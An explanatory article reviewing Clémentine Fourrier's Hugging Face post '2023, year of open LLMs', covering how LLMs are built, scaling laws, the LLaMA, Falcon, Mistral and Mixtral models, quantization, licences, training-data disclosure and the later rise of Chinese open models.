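# Clémentine Fourrier's "2023, year of open LLMs" on the Hugging Face blog

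## The post, its author and its subject

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts text. After training on a very large collection of documents, it can answer questions, translate or write code. In 2023 some developers offered their models only through their own products, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Others published the model files, so anyone with suitable hardware could run and change the models. *2023, year of open LLMs*, published on the Hugging Face blog on 18 December 2023, reviews that year's downloadable models. It starts with the large models of 2022 and ends with Mixtral, which the French startup Mistral had released that month.

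Clémentine Fourrier wrote "2023, year of open LLMs" for the Hugging Face blog. On her timeline, she lists the post under December 2023 and an article with the same title in French, published in the French science magazine *La Recherche*, under April 2024. She wrote the post for people who had heard of LLMs but might not know how they are made. The first section explains the ingredients of an LLM from scratch, and she tells readers who already know them to skim it.

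At the time, Fourrier worked on evaluation at Hugging Face, testing what models can do. Her best-known project there was the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. According to her homepage, 11,000 models were tested for it between 2023 and 2025. She had trained as a geologist and then taken a doctorate at the French research institute Inria. In *Benchmarks 201*, a July 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, she recalled that her team had listed possible research topics and nobody wanted evaluation, so she spent a month reading every paper she could find on it.

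Her present position is unclear. Her homepage still described her as leading evaluation at Hugging Face in December 2025. Her Hugging Face profile still listed the company among her organisations in June 2026, but this does not prove she worked there. LLMpeople's *Clémentine Fourrier*, an entry in a third-party directory, gives 2025 as the end of her Hugging Face role and links her to Mistral. Neither of her own pages mentions Mistral, so the move is unconfirmed.

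Fourrier's employer, Hugging Face, had a stake in the subject. It runs a website where developers publish models and datasets, builds its own models and, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), plays a central role in coordinating open-source AI. According to its job advertisement *Community ML Research Engineer, non-AI scientific fields* (2026), the site has over 11 million users and 2 million shared models. The company sells enterprise plans and hosted computing to people who use those models, so it gains when more of them build on open ones. In her opening paragraph, Fourrier credits open models with reproducible research, wider participation, easier scrutiny of bias and a lower carbon footprint, and mentions no drawback. Her timeline also includes the research papers for two models in the review, BLOOM and Zephyr. Her case for openness is therefore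 best read as the company's position, but anyone can check the facts about particular models against the developers' papers.

### What goes into a model

Fourrier presents model-making as a recipe. A model's architecture is its mathematical design, which determines what parameters (adjustable numbers) it has and how they act on an input. Most strong models of 2023 used a variant of the decoder-only Transformer, which predicts what comes next from the text so far. The training dataset supplies the examples, which may be prose, code or structured data such as tables.

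A model can only process numbers, so a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and gives each a number. A typical tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Developers also measure datasets in tokens, and according to Hugging Face, those of 2023 ranged from several hundred billion to several trillion. Finally, developers choose the training hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how much each new example can change the model's parameters.

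Training then gives the parameters their values, called weights. Hugging Face's June 2023 post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains how a trained model uses them. Given a piece of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build whole sentences.

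This process produces a pretrained or base model. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller and usually more specialised dataset, at a fraction of the original cost. Fourrier's argument for openness depends largely on that difference in cost, because once one organisation has paid for pretraining, people with small budgets can build on the result.

Almost all the pretrained models of 2023 came with a second version for conversation. The simplest way to make one is to fine-tune on dialogues, or on instructions paired with good answers. People can write those examples, or developers can collect them from a stronger model such as GPT-4, which is called distillation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes more work. The model produces several answers to a prompt and people rank them. Developers train a "preference model" to predict the rankings and use its scores to adjust the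 language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same rankings to adjust the language model without a preference model. Fourrier thought its results looked about as good as RLHF's.

Users also had methods that needed fewer computing resources. They could freeze a model's weights and train only a small set of added ones, called adapters, or merge several models that shared an architecture, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, let them run models that would otherwise not have fitted in memory. In Fourrier's example, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 66 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 33 at 8 bits and around 16 at 4 bits. Quantization loses some precision, but she describes the loss as very limited for the bigger models.

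### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

When people speak of access to an open model, Fourrier notes, they mostly mean access to its weights. That is a weaker condition than open source, and it helps to keep the terms apart:

- An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has described the training data.
- An **open-source model** also comes with its code, sufficient information about its training data and a licence that permits free use.
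- A **closed model**, such as GPT-4, is available only through its developer's product or programming interface.

Fourrier uses "open source" loosely, for downloadable models in general, but she calls GPT-NeoX-20B, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, "entirely open source" because its data was public too. *Large Language Models for Conducting Advanced Text Analytics Information Systems Research* (2023), from the same month, defines the term more strictly, requiring access to architecture, code and training data. Raschka (2023), in *AI and Open Source in 2023*, qualifies the term, writing of "open-source (or rather openly available)" models. Many of the models in Fourrier's review are only open-weight, because their developers did not disclose the training data.

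### How the Open LLM Leaderboard worked

The leaderboard began when two Hugging Face researchers, Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall, tried to compare their own results with those in published papers. They could not, because developers reported scores without the code that produced them and often chose the test conditions that suited their model best. So they tested a few models themselves under identical conditions and published a list of the results. Outsiders began submitting models, and after about six weeks Fourrier and the engineer Nathan Habib took over the project.

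Every model answered the same questions in the same order. Hugging Face ran the tests with a library from EleutherAI, using spare capacity on its research cluster at the lowest priority, and charged developers nothing. Fourrier told Latent Space that in mid-2024, testing a model with 70 billion parameters took around 20 hours on a machine that rented for about $100 an hour, or roughly $2,000 at public prices. A high rank could be worth far more than that to a startup, and some wrote to thank her team, saying their position had brought them a funding round.

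Most of the tests were multiple-choice. MMLU, for example, has questions in 57 fields with four possible answers each. There are several ways to extract an answer from a model, and in June 2023 Hugging Face found that the choice could reverse a ranking. Its team scored the same models on the same questions with three different programs:

| How the program reads the answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
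|---|---|---|
| Most probable of the letters A to D (original MMLU code) | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Letter the model writes (Stanford's HELM) | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| Most probable full answer (EleutherAI's library, early 2023) | 48.8% | 52.7% |

Meta's LLaMA led under two of the three programs. The leaderboard used the third, which ranked Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, above it. EleutherAI's contributors then changed their library to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the models. Hugging Face also removed another test, DROP, because the software had treated a full stop as the end of an answer, which cut decimal numbers short. Fourrier published a post on DROP in the same month as her review of the year.

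The leaderboard ranked open models against one another. Its tagline, still visible in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, was "Track, rank and evaluate open LLMs and chatbots". Including closed models was technically difficult because the preferred scoring method needs the model's probabilities, which closed interfaces do not always expose. So when Fourrier writes that the models of late 2023 brought "steady increases on the leaderboards", she is comparing them with earlier open models, and she could not use the ranking to measure how far any of them stood from GPT-4.

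Not every gain on the leaderboard reflected a better model. In June 2024, Fourrier, Habib and colleagues reported in Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that some newer models had probably been trained on test questions or on something very close to them. Two of the tests, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, had been included in fine-tuning datasets. Models had also reached the human baseline on three others. The team replaced all the tests with six harder ones, but the new version had measurement problems too. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its software had rejected correct mathematical answers over their formatting, and that some models moved more than 200 places. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on the company's site that the leaderboard had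 been retired.

### Order, takeaways and omissions

After the recipe, Fourrier turns to 2022, when developers shifted their attention from the size of models to the amount of training data. The longest part of the post follows the releases of 2023, first the pretrained models and then the methods for turning them into chatbots. A season-by-season account of the datasets and fine-tuned models that outside researchers and hobbyists published comes next. She then explains merging, adapters and quantization, and looks ahead to new architectures. Her six closing takeaways, in paraphrase, are:

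- Large companies, startups and research labs all released open models, and the community experimented with them at a rate nobody had seen before.
- Early in the year developers described their training data. By the end many disclosed nothing about it, and nobody could reproduce their models.
- Strong open models came from new places, including China.
- Users had more ways than ever to adapt a model, among them RLHF, adapters and merging.
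- Smaller models and better quantization put LLMs within reach of many more people.
- New architectures appeared, and it was too early to know whether they would replace the Transformer.

To keep the post to a manageable length, Fourrier leaves out models for writing code, except one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. She names specialised mathematics and coding datasets without discussing them. She also leaves out tools for running models, such as llama.cpp, ollama and vLLM. This makes her account of access incomplete, because quantization lets a model fit into a laptop's memory, but someone still had to write software to run it there. Willison (2023), in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, recalls that in January he expected to wait years for a useful model on his own computer. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published code that ran LLaMA on a MacBook.

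Other reviews of the year were broader. Simon Willison, a software developer, also covered security flaws and the ethics of training on other people's work. He pointed readers to the Open LLM Leaderboard for fine-tuned models, adding that any count of them would be out of date within hours. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher writing in October, covered copyright, image generation and the finances of AI companies alongside open models. Nathan Lambert's review in his newsletter, Interconnects (2023), is mainly a guide to the 55 posts he had written that year, including a defence of the leaderboard. He called open versus closed models the year's biggest theme in LLMs.

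Unlike the other three, Fourrier goes through the releases month by month with parameter and token counts. But Raschka and Willison both compare open models with the best closed ones, which she does not attempt, and find the open models behind.

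## From larger models to more training data: LLaMA to Mixtral

Until early 2022, developers expected to improve language models mainly by adding parameters. Fourrier attributes this to two ideas, scaling laws and emergent abilities, but does not distinguish between them. A scaling law describes smooth improvement as a model grows, whereas emergent abilities are skills that seem to appear suddenly above a certain size. The open models of 2022 were about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. BLOOM, a multilingual model built by about 1,000 researchers, had 176 billion, and Meta's OPT had 175 billion. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu, had 130 billion.

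Their developers trained them on little text for models of this size. By Fourrier's figures, BLOOM was trained on 350 billion tokens, GLM-130B on 400 billion and OPT on 180 billion, or roughly one to three tokens per parameter. Running the models also took a lot of memory. She estimates that a model with 100 billion parameters needs 220 gigabytes, and the largest graphics processors (GPUs) in common use for AI then had 80.

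### Chinchilla and the best use of a training budget

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) estimates training compute with the usual formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the model's size must therefore halve its training data.

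In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which asked how best to divide the budget. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset were. The second term shrinks as parameters increase, and the third as tokens increase. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the next step, substituting D = C/6N and finding the N that minimizes the loss. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the budget. The DeepMind team found them nearly equal. With α at about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A,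 the ratio comes to 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with four times the compute should therefore double both the model and the data.

DeepMind tested the prediction against its own Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. Chinchilla was 40% of the size of BLOOM and OPT, and was trained on nearly eight times as much data as OPT. Fourrier instead describes it as a third of the size of the open models of 2022, with three to four times the data.

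Other researchers have confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, but the exact ratio is less certain, and twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed DeepMind's data, and disputes DeepMind's estimates for the formula and their narrow margins of error. It also cites work in which better data lowered the best ratio.

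### LLaMA and the cost of running a model

Chinchilla's ratio minimises the compute used for training but leaves out inference, the running of the finished model, which uses compute for as long as anyone uses the model. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, designed Meta's first LLaMA models with inference in mind. A small model trained for longer may take more compute to train than a large one of equal quality, but it takes less to run. DeepMind's ratio would give a 10-billion-parameter model 200 billion tokens, but Meta's team found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

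By the 6ND estimate, LLaMA-13B took about a quarter as many operations to train as GPT-3. GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³, and LLaMA-13B took 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion, or 7.8 × 10²². LLaMA-13B also needs about a thirteenth as much arithmetic to process each token, because that amount depends on the number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (10²² operations) |
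|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175B | 300B | 1.7 | 32 |
| BLOOM | 176B | 350B | 2 | 37 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | 59 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7B | 1T | 149 | 4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13B | 1T | 77 | 8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2B | 1.4T | 21 | 55 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7B | 2T | 286 | 8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 2T | 29 | 84 |
| Falcon-180B | 180B | 3.5T | 19 | 378 |

Only the smaller LLaMA models departed far from DeepMind's ratio. Meta trained the largest on 21 tokens per parameter, almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio. Fourrier lists the smallest as "6B", but it had 6.7 billion parameters and Meta called it 7B.

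Touvron and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU. In their table of common-sense tests, it leads on five of the seven for which GPT-3 has a score. Some margins are tiny, such as 79.2% against 78.9% on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday scenarios, but matching a model 13 times larger was still remarkable. The 65-billion-parameter version trailed Chinchilla by a few points on MMLU, possibly because Meta had trained it on far fewer books and academic papers.

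Small models were cheap to run, but training the larger ones still required a wealthy company's budget. Training LLaMA-65B used 2,048 GPUs for about 21 days, or roughly a million GPU-hours.

### Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B

After LLaMA, developers made only small changes to the architecture and published their designs with the weights, so Fourrier concludes that models differed mainly in training data and licences. Some of those changes, however, noticeably reduced the computing resources needed to run the models.

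Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token use information from earlier ones. It runs in parallel units called heads. As the model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token, normally a separate set for each head. In a long conversation, this cache can take up gigabytes. The Technology Innovation Institute shrank the cache in its Falcon models by having many heads share one set.

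Falcon's other contribution was a training set made mostly of carefully filtered web pages. Fourrier gives the sizes of the June 2023 models as 7 and 30 billion parameters, but Hugging Face's own leaderboard showed that the larger one had 40 billion. The institute then released Falcon-180B, which went against the trend towards small models. It was trained at close to Chinchilla's ratio, with about seven times the compute used for LLaMA-65B. Its weights take up 360 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

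Meta released Llama 2 in July, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It trained every size on 2 trillion tokens, more than it had used for LLaMA, and doubled the length of text the model could handle to 4,096 tokens. In the 70-billion version, 64 attention heads share eight sets of cached results, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Meta also collected over a million human comparisons between answers to train the chat versions with RLHF.

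Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September. It brought grouped-query attention to a small model and added a sliding window, so that each layer attends to only the previous 4,096 tokens. Information from further back can still reach the current token, because each layer builds on the output of the layer below. In Mistral's own tests, the model beat Llama 2 13B on every reported benchmark. It is impossible to tell how much of that came from the architecture, because Mistral did not disclose how many tokens it trained the model on.

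Developers took up Mistral's models at once. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, shows Mistral's share of newly adapted models peaking at 57% in December 2023, the month of Fourrier's post.

### How Mixtral works

Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released that December, separates the size of a model from the cost of running it. A standard Transformer layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own and holds most of the layer's parameters. Mixtral has 32 layers, and each contains eight alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. A token passes through a layer as follows:

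1. The attention block, which all tokens use, combines the token with information from earlier ones.
2. A router, which is a small set of learned weights, computes a score for each of the eight experts.
3. The software keeps the two highest scores and converts them into proportions that add up to one, such as 0.7 and 0.3.
4. Those two experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs in these proportions.
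5. The result moves to the next layer, where another router chooses among eight other experts.

Fourrier wrongly describes Mixtral as "8 sub-models (transformer decoders)", with a router that picks the best two for each input. An expert is one block inside one layer and cannot produce text by itself. In every layer, the router chooses two experts for each token, from 28 possible pairs.

Readers can make the same mistake with the name 8x7B, since eight models with 7 billion parameters each would have 56 billion in total. Each expert has about 176 million parameters, so the eight experts in each of the 32 layers add up to 45.1 billion. The attention blocks and other shared parts add 1.6 billion, for a total of 46.7 billion. Each token uses two experts per layer, or 11.3 billion parameters across all layers, plus the shared parts, for a total of 12.9 billion.

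Mixtral therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as LLaMA-13B, but all 46.7 billion parameters still have to be loaded into memory because the next token may need any of the experts.

### Quantization and adapters

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. In a simple scheme, the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale for each block. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, the scale might be 0.1. A weight of 0.23 then becomes the whole number 2, which the software reads back as 0.2. Small errors like this across millions of weights can affect the output.

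The bare weights are easy to calculate, because 16 bits are two bytes. Fourrier's example of a 30-billion model comes out slightly higher:

| Bits per weight | 30B model, weights alone | 30B model, Fourrier's figure | Mixtral, weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60 GB | 66 GB | 93 GB |
| 8 | 30 GB | 33 GB | 47 GB |
| 4 | 15 GB | about 16 GB | 23 GB |

Fourrier does not explain the difference. Her figure for a 100-billion model is also 10% above the bare weights, so she probably added a flat allowance for the software. Her figure for a 30-billion model may instead come from LLaMA, since the model many users called LLaMA-30B had 32.5 billion parameters, which fill 65 gigabytes at 16 bits. Either way, the cache for a long text takes additional memory.

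Adapters save memory during fine-tuning. In LoRA, a common method, a developer freezes a table of, say, 4,096 by 4,096 weights and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. If the thin tables are eight numbers wide, the developer trains about 66,000 weights instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Users can then share the small file of trained weights, and others can download the base model separately.

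*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that quantized models grew from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Models using adapters or similar methods rose from 6.1% to 8.8% over the same period, while merged models, the product of what Fourrier called an "amazing technique", fell from 3.8% to 1.3%.

Her example of a company's merge was also mistaken. She describes SOLAR, from the South Korean company Upstage, as a "larger merge of models", but Upstage built it from a single model. The company took two copies of Mistral 7B's 32 layers, removed the last eight from one copy and the first eight from the other, stacked the remaining 48, and trained the enlarged model further.

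### What became of the new architectures

Fourrier ended by asking whether a new architecture would replace the Transformer, and gave Mixtral as one candidate. Mixtral is itself a Transformer with a different feed-forward block, so its success would not mean the Transformer had been replaced. Its mixture-of-experts design did spread to later models. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Kimi K2, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion. In Longpre and colleagues' data, mixture-of-experts models still made up only 1.6% of downloads in 2025, because most people download much smaller models.

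Her other candidates, Mamba and StripedHyena, were state space models. A Transformer's cache grows with every token, while a state space model keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each step, so a long text needs no more memory than a short one. In Mamba, how the model updates the summary depends on the token, so it can retain some information and discard the rest. But a fixed-size summary loses detail, which makes it harder to recall an exact phrase from much earlier in the text.

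No pure state space model displaced the Transformer, but developers began to combine the two. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models mix Mamba layers with attention layers and also use experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next replaces three-quarters of its attention layers with a related method that also keeps a fixed-size summary. Lambert and Brand found that two weeks after release, Nemotron 3 Super had 19 times as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model of similar size had at the same age.

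Experts and quantization also let developers return to very large models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's August 2026 report, the largest new open model from China in each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Most users kept to much smaller models. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the average size of a downloaded model at 20.8 billion parameters in 2025, up from 827 million in 2023, but the median rose only from 326 to 406 million. These figures include many small models that do not generate text, such as models for search and classification.

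### The rise of Chinese developers

Fourrier called the rise of Chinese open models a notable event of late 2023. She named Alibaba's Qwen, a coding model from DeepSeek, and 01.AI's Yi, which has up to 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. She wrote that the whole Qwen series was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, but that is right only for the 7-billion-parameter model. Alibaba trained the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions on 3 trillion.

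She noticed the trend early. By Lambert and Brand's count, only 10% of new adaptations in November 2023 were based on Chinese models. By February 2026 that share was 70%, and in their separate count by developer, Qwen alone had 69%. Meta's Llama led in the second half of 2024, peaking at 44%, then fell to 11%. Europe's share, which had depended on Mistral, dropped to 4%.

Downloads also moved towards China, but estimates of its share range from 17% to 56%, depending on what the researchers count:

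| Source | Period | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion (56%) | 723 million (35%) | Every request for the files of about 1,500 leading language models |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | About one year | 41% | Not given | Downloads from its site |
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Models of all kinds created in that period, at most one download per user per day |

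All three sources put China first, but Longpre and colleagues' figure is low, partly because they include image and speech models and credit downloads to whoever uploaded the file. If a volunteer group quantizes a Qwen model and uploads it, downloads of that version are credited to the group. One such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, nearly as many as all Chinese developers together. Lambert and Brand's count is closer to Fourrier's subject because it includes only language models.

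None of them measures how many people use a model. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers, while an automated test may download the same file every day. Longpre and colleagues note that tests for vLLM, a program for running models, kept downloading a tiny version of OPT long after anyone had much reason to use it. Company figures are also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. That averages 500 million a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand recorded for Qwen in February, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

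The amount of text that models process is a better indication of use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the Chinese share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Lambert and Brand treat this as support for their download figures. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter data because the service has a limited range of users and models and favours models that are hard to get elsewhere. The traffic data are therefore better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

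American developers now build on Chinese models too. 华尔街见闻 reports that most open models with over 100 billion parameters published from the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones. Developers had made over 170,000 models from Qwen by late November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. New releases from Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and the American startup Thinking Machines also drew attention that autumn. Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini gained likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier Western model, which put it 17th in the popularity ranking.

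## Licences and the disclosure of training data

Fourrier saw training data and licences as the two main differences between models. A licence sets out what users may do with the weights, while disclosure determines whether they can find out what the model was trained on. A developer can combine a permissive licence with little disclosure, or the reverse, and several did so in 2023.

Fourrier says much more about data than about licences. She describes only three licences: LLaMA's as non-commercial, Llama 2's as permissive, and that of MosaicML's MPT as allowing commercial use. None of her six takeaways mentions licences.

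| Model (2023) | Licence | Commercial use | What the developer said about the data | Data released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February) | Meta's research licence for the weights | No | Seven sources, with the share of each | No, but the sources were public |
| Pythia (April) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | The Pile, a public dataset | Yes, in the exact training order |
| MPT (May) | Apache 2.0 for the base models | Yes | Named sources and their mix | Not as a package, but it drew on public datasets |
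| Falcon 40B (May) | Its developer's own, then Apache 2.0 | With royalties, then freely | Mostly filtered web pages, plus named sources of books, code and discussions | Part of the web data |
| Llama 2 (July) | Meta's community licence | Yes, except for the largest companies | "Publicly available sources" | No |
| Mistral 7B (September) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Nothing in its paper | No |
| Mixtral (December) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | From the open web, with a larger share of multilingual text than Mistral 7B | No |

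From LLaMA to Mistral, licences became less restrictive while descriptions of the training data became shorter. Meta itemised LLaMA's training data but banned commercial use of the model. Five months later, it released Llama 2 under a commercial licence and described the data only in a vague phrase. Mistral's model had the freest licence and the least information about its data. EleutherAI's Pythia was the exception, with both a free licence and public data.

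### What the licences allowed

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material, and covers the patents involved. LLaMA's terms were much narrower. According to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, Meta put LLaMA under the GNU General Public License, a free-software licence, but restricted the models to research. Fourrier writes that the non-commercial licence limited adoption. The licence probably held back companies more than researchers and hobbyists, since she lists Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and several other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA.

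The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) changed Falcon's licence terms twice. The first licence, which TII (2023) published in May, adapted Apache 2.0 but required royalties from commercial users. On 31 May, AIwire (2023) reported that Falcon 40B had moved to the standard Apache 2.0 licence, without royalties. For the much larger Falcon 180B, released in September, TII returned to its own terms. TII explains that companies may build and sell products with that model on their own or rented machines, but the licence restricts offering customers shared access to a hosted copy.

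Llama 2's terms are more complicated. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release to ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse. That month was June 2023, as Fortune (2023) noted, so a company that grew past the threshold later does not need to ask. Very few companies were that large.

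Another clause, which mattered to far more developers, forbids using Llama 2 or its output to improve another large language model. A developer could train a new version of Llama 2 on Llama 2's answers, but could not use them to train Mistral 7B. Fourrier describes distillation as a common way to make chat models and does not mention this limit. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune he thought Meta wanted "a little bit of control" over who used the model and for what. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, from 2025, keeps the 700-million threshold but drops the ban on using outputs to improve other models.

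Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, disagreed. An open-source licence may not discriminate against any group of users or any field of work, and the OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that Llama 2's licence does both. The user threshold excludes some companies, and the list of prohibited uses rules out work on controlled substances and the operation of critical infrastructure, some of which could benefit society. The OSI also considered a requirement to obey the law a problem where laws conflict or are unjust. It did not dispute Meta's wish to restrict competitors, only its use of the term "open source".

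According to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*, EleutherAI took the same position but welcomed the licence as Meta's most permissive yet. Fourrier's word "permissive" is therefore fair by comparison with LLaMA. Meta's later licences moved further from the Open Source Initiative's standard. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the OSI complained that newer versions kept the old restrictions and also excluded people in the European Union.

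### What developers said about their data

The LLaMA paper by Touvron and colleagues lists the sources of the training text and their proportions. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67%, and C4, a cleaned dataset made from the same archive, another 15%. Wikipedia, books and code from GitHub made up 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. The paper also describes the filters. For example, Meta trained a classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest. Meta trained the model on most of the text once, and on Wikipedia and the books about twice. This was enough detail for outsiders to attempt a copy of the dataset, and a project called RedPajama published one within two months.

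In *Llama 2*, the paper on the next model, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) name none of their data sources. They report that the data came from publicly available sources and not from Meta's products, that they tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information, and that they gave extra weight to the most factual sources. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in security research with language models, lists what developers disclosed about popular models. Its entry for Llama 2 is hardly more informative than its entry for GPT-4, a closed model. The entry for GPT-3, also closed, is more detailed than either because OpenAI had listed its sources in 2020.

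Mistral disclosed even less. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes the architecture in detail but leaves out the pretraining data. Mistral made the chat version with public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, which the paper does not name. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) adds only that Mixtral's data came from "the open Web", a phrase Fourrier quotes about Mistral 7B. The later paper, *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), reports an increase in the proportion of multilingual text but gives no figures. Willison (*9th January 2024*, 2024) called the omission "unsurprising but disappointing".

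Mistral AI still keeps its datasets private and tells customers that this protects its intellectual property and the quality of its models. Disclosure also carried a legal risk. LLaMA's training text included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and writers who sued Meta in July 2023 cited the LLaMA paper's description of its training data.

### Could anyone reproduce the models?

Fourrier's claim that nobody could reproduce the later releases holds for Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, but some of the earlier models were not reproducible either. Researchers can rebuild every batch of Pythia's training text in the original order, but they could at best assemble a dataset similar to LLaMA's, because Meta described how it built the dataset without releasing the files.

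The claim is also too broad for late 2023. Fourrier mentions StableLM-3B-4E1T, a small model from Stability AI, as having a detailed technical report. She places it just before the change, but it came out after Llama 2. She does not mention Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project released in December 2023 with its training data, code and intermediate versions. DeepSeek partly described the training data for its coding model, giving the proportions of code (87%) and ordinary text (13%).

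Few people could have repeated Llama 2's training even with the data. Touvron and colleagues report that the smallest model took about 184,000 GPU-hours to train and the largest about 1.7 million. But published data is useful for more than repeating the training, as the Pythia project showed.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and saved 154 snapshots of each, so they could go back to a snapshot and repeat the rest of the training with altered text. When they made most pronouns feminine in the last 7% or 21% of training, the models showed less gender bias on a targeted test. They also found that models were equally likely to memorise a passage whether they saw it early or late in training. Outsiders cannot run either experiment on Mistral 7B. The trade-off was that Pythia scored only about as well as OPT at the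 same size, well short of the best models of 2023.

Researchers can sometimes identify part of the training data that a developer doesn't disclose. Biderman and colleagues got Jurassic-1, a closed model, to reproduce passages of its training text, and found from these that it had been trained on the Pile. They then confirmed this privately with the model's developers.

### How merging obscures a model's history

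Users add more uncertainty when they fine-tune and merge models. If a weight is 0.50 in one model and 0.25 in the other, a simple average gives 0.375, which can cancel out what one of the models learned. If the weight was 0.30 in the base model they share, the first model raised it by 0.20 and the second lowered it by 0.05. A method called TIES discards very small changes, compares the rest, keeps the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. Here it would keep the increase and set the weight to 0.50.

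Someone can merge two models without having the data either was trained on, or knowing what it was. Fourrier warns that each merge makes the data and the model's history harder to trace, because many datasets are compiled from other datasets and many models are fine-tuned from models that were themselves fine-tuned. Test questions in one model's training data can therefore raise a merged model's benchmark score without its maker knowing.

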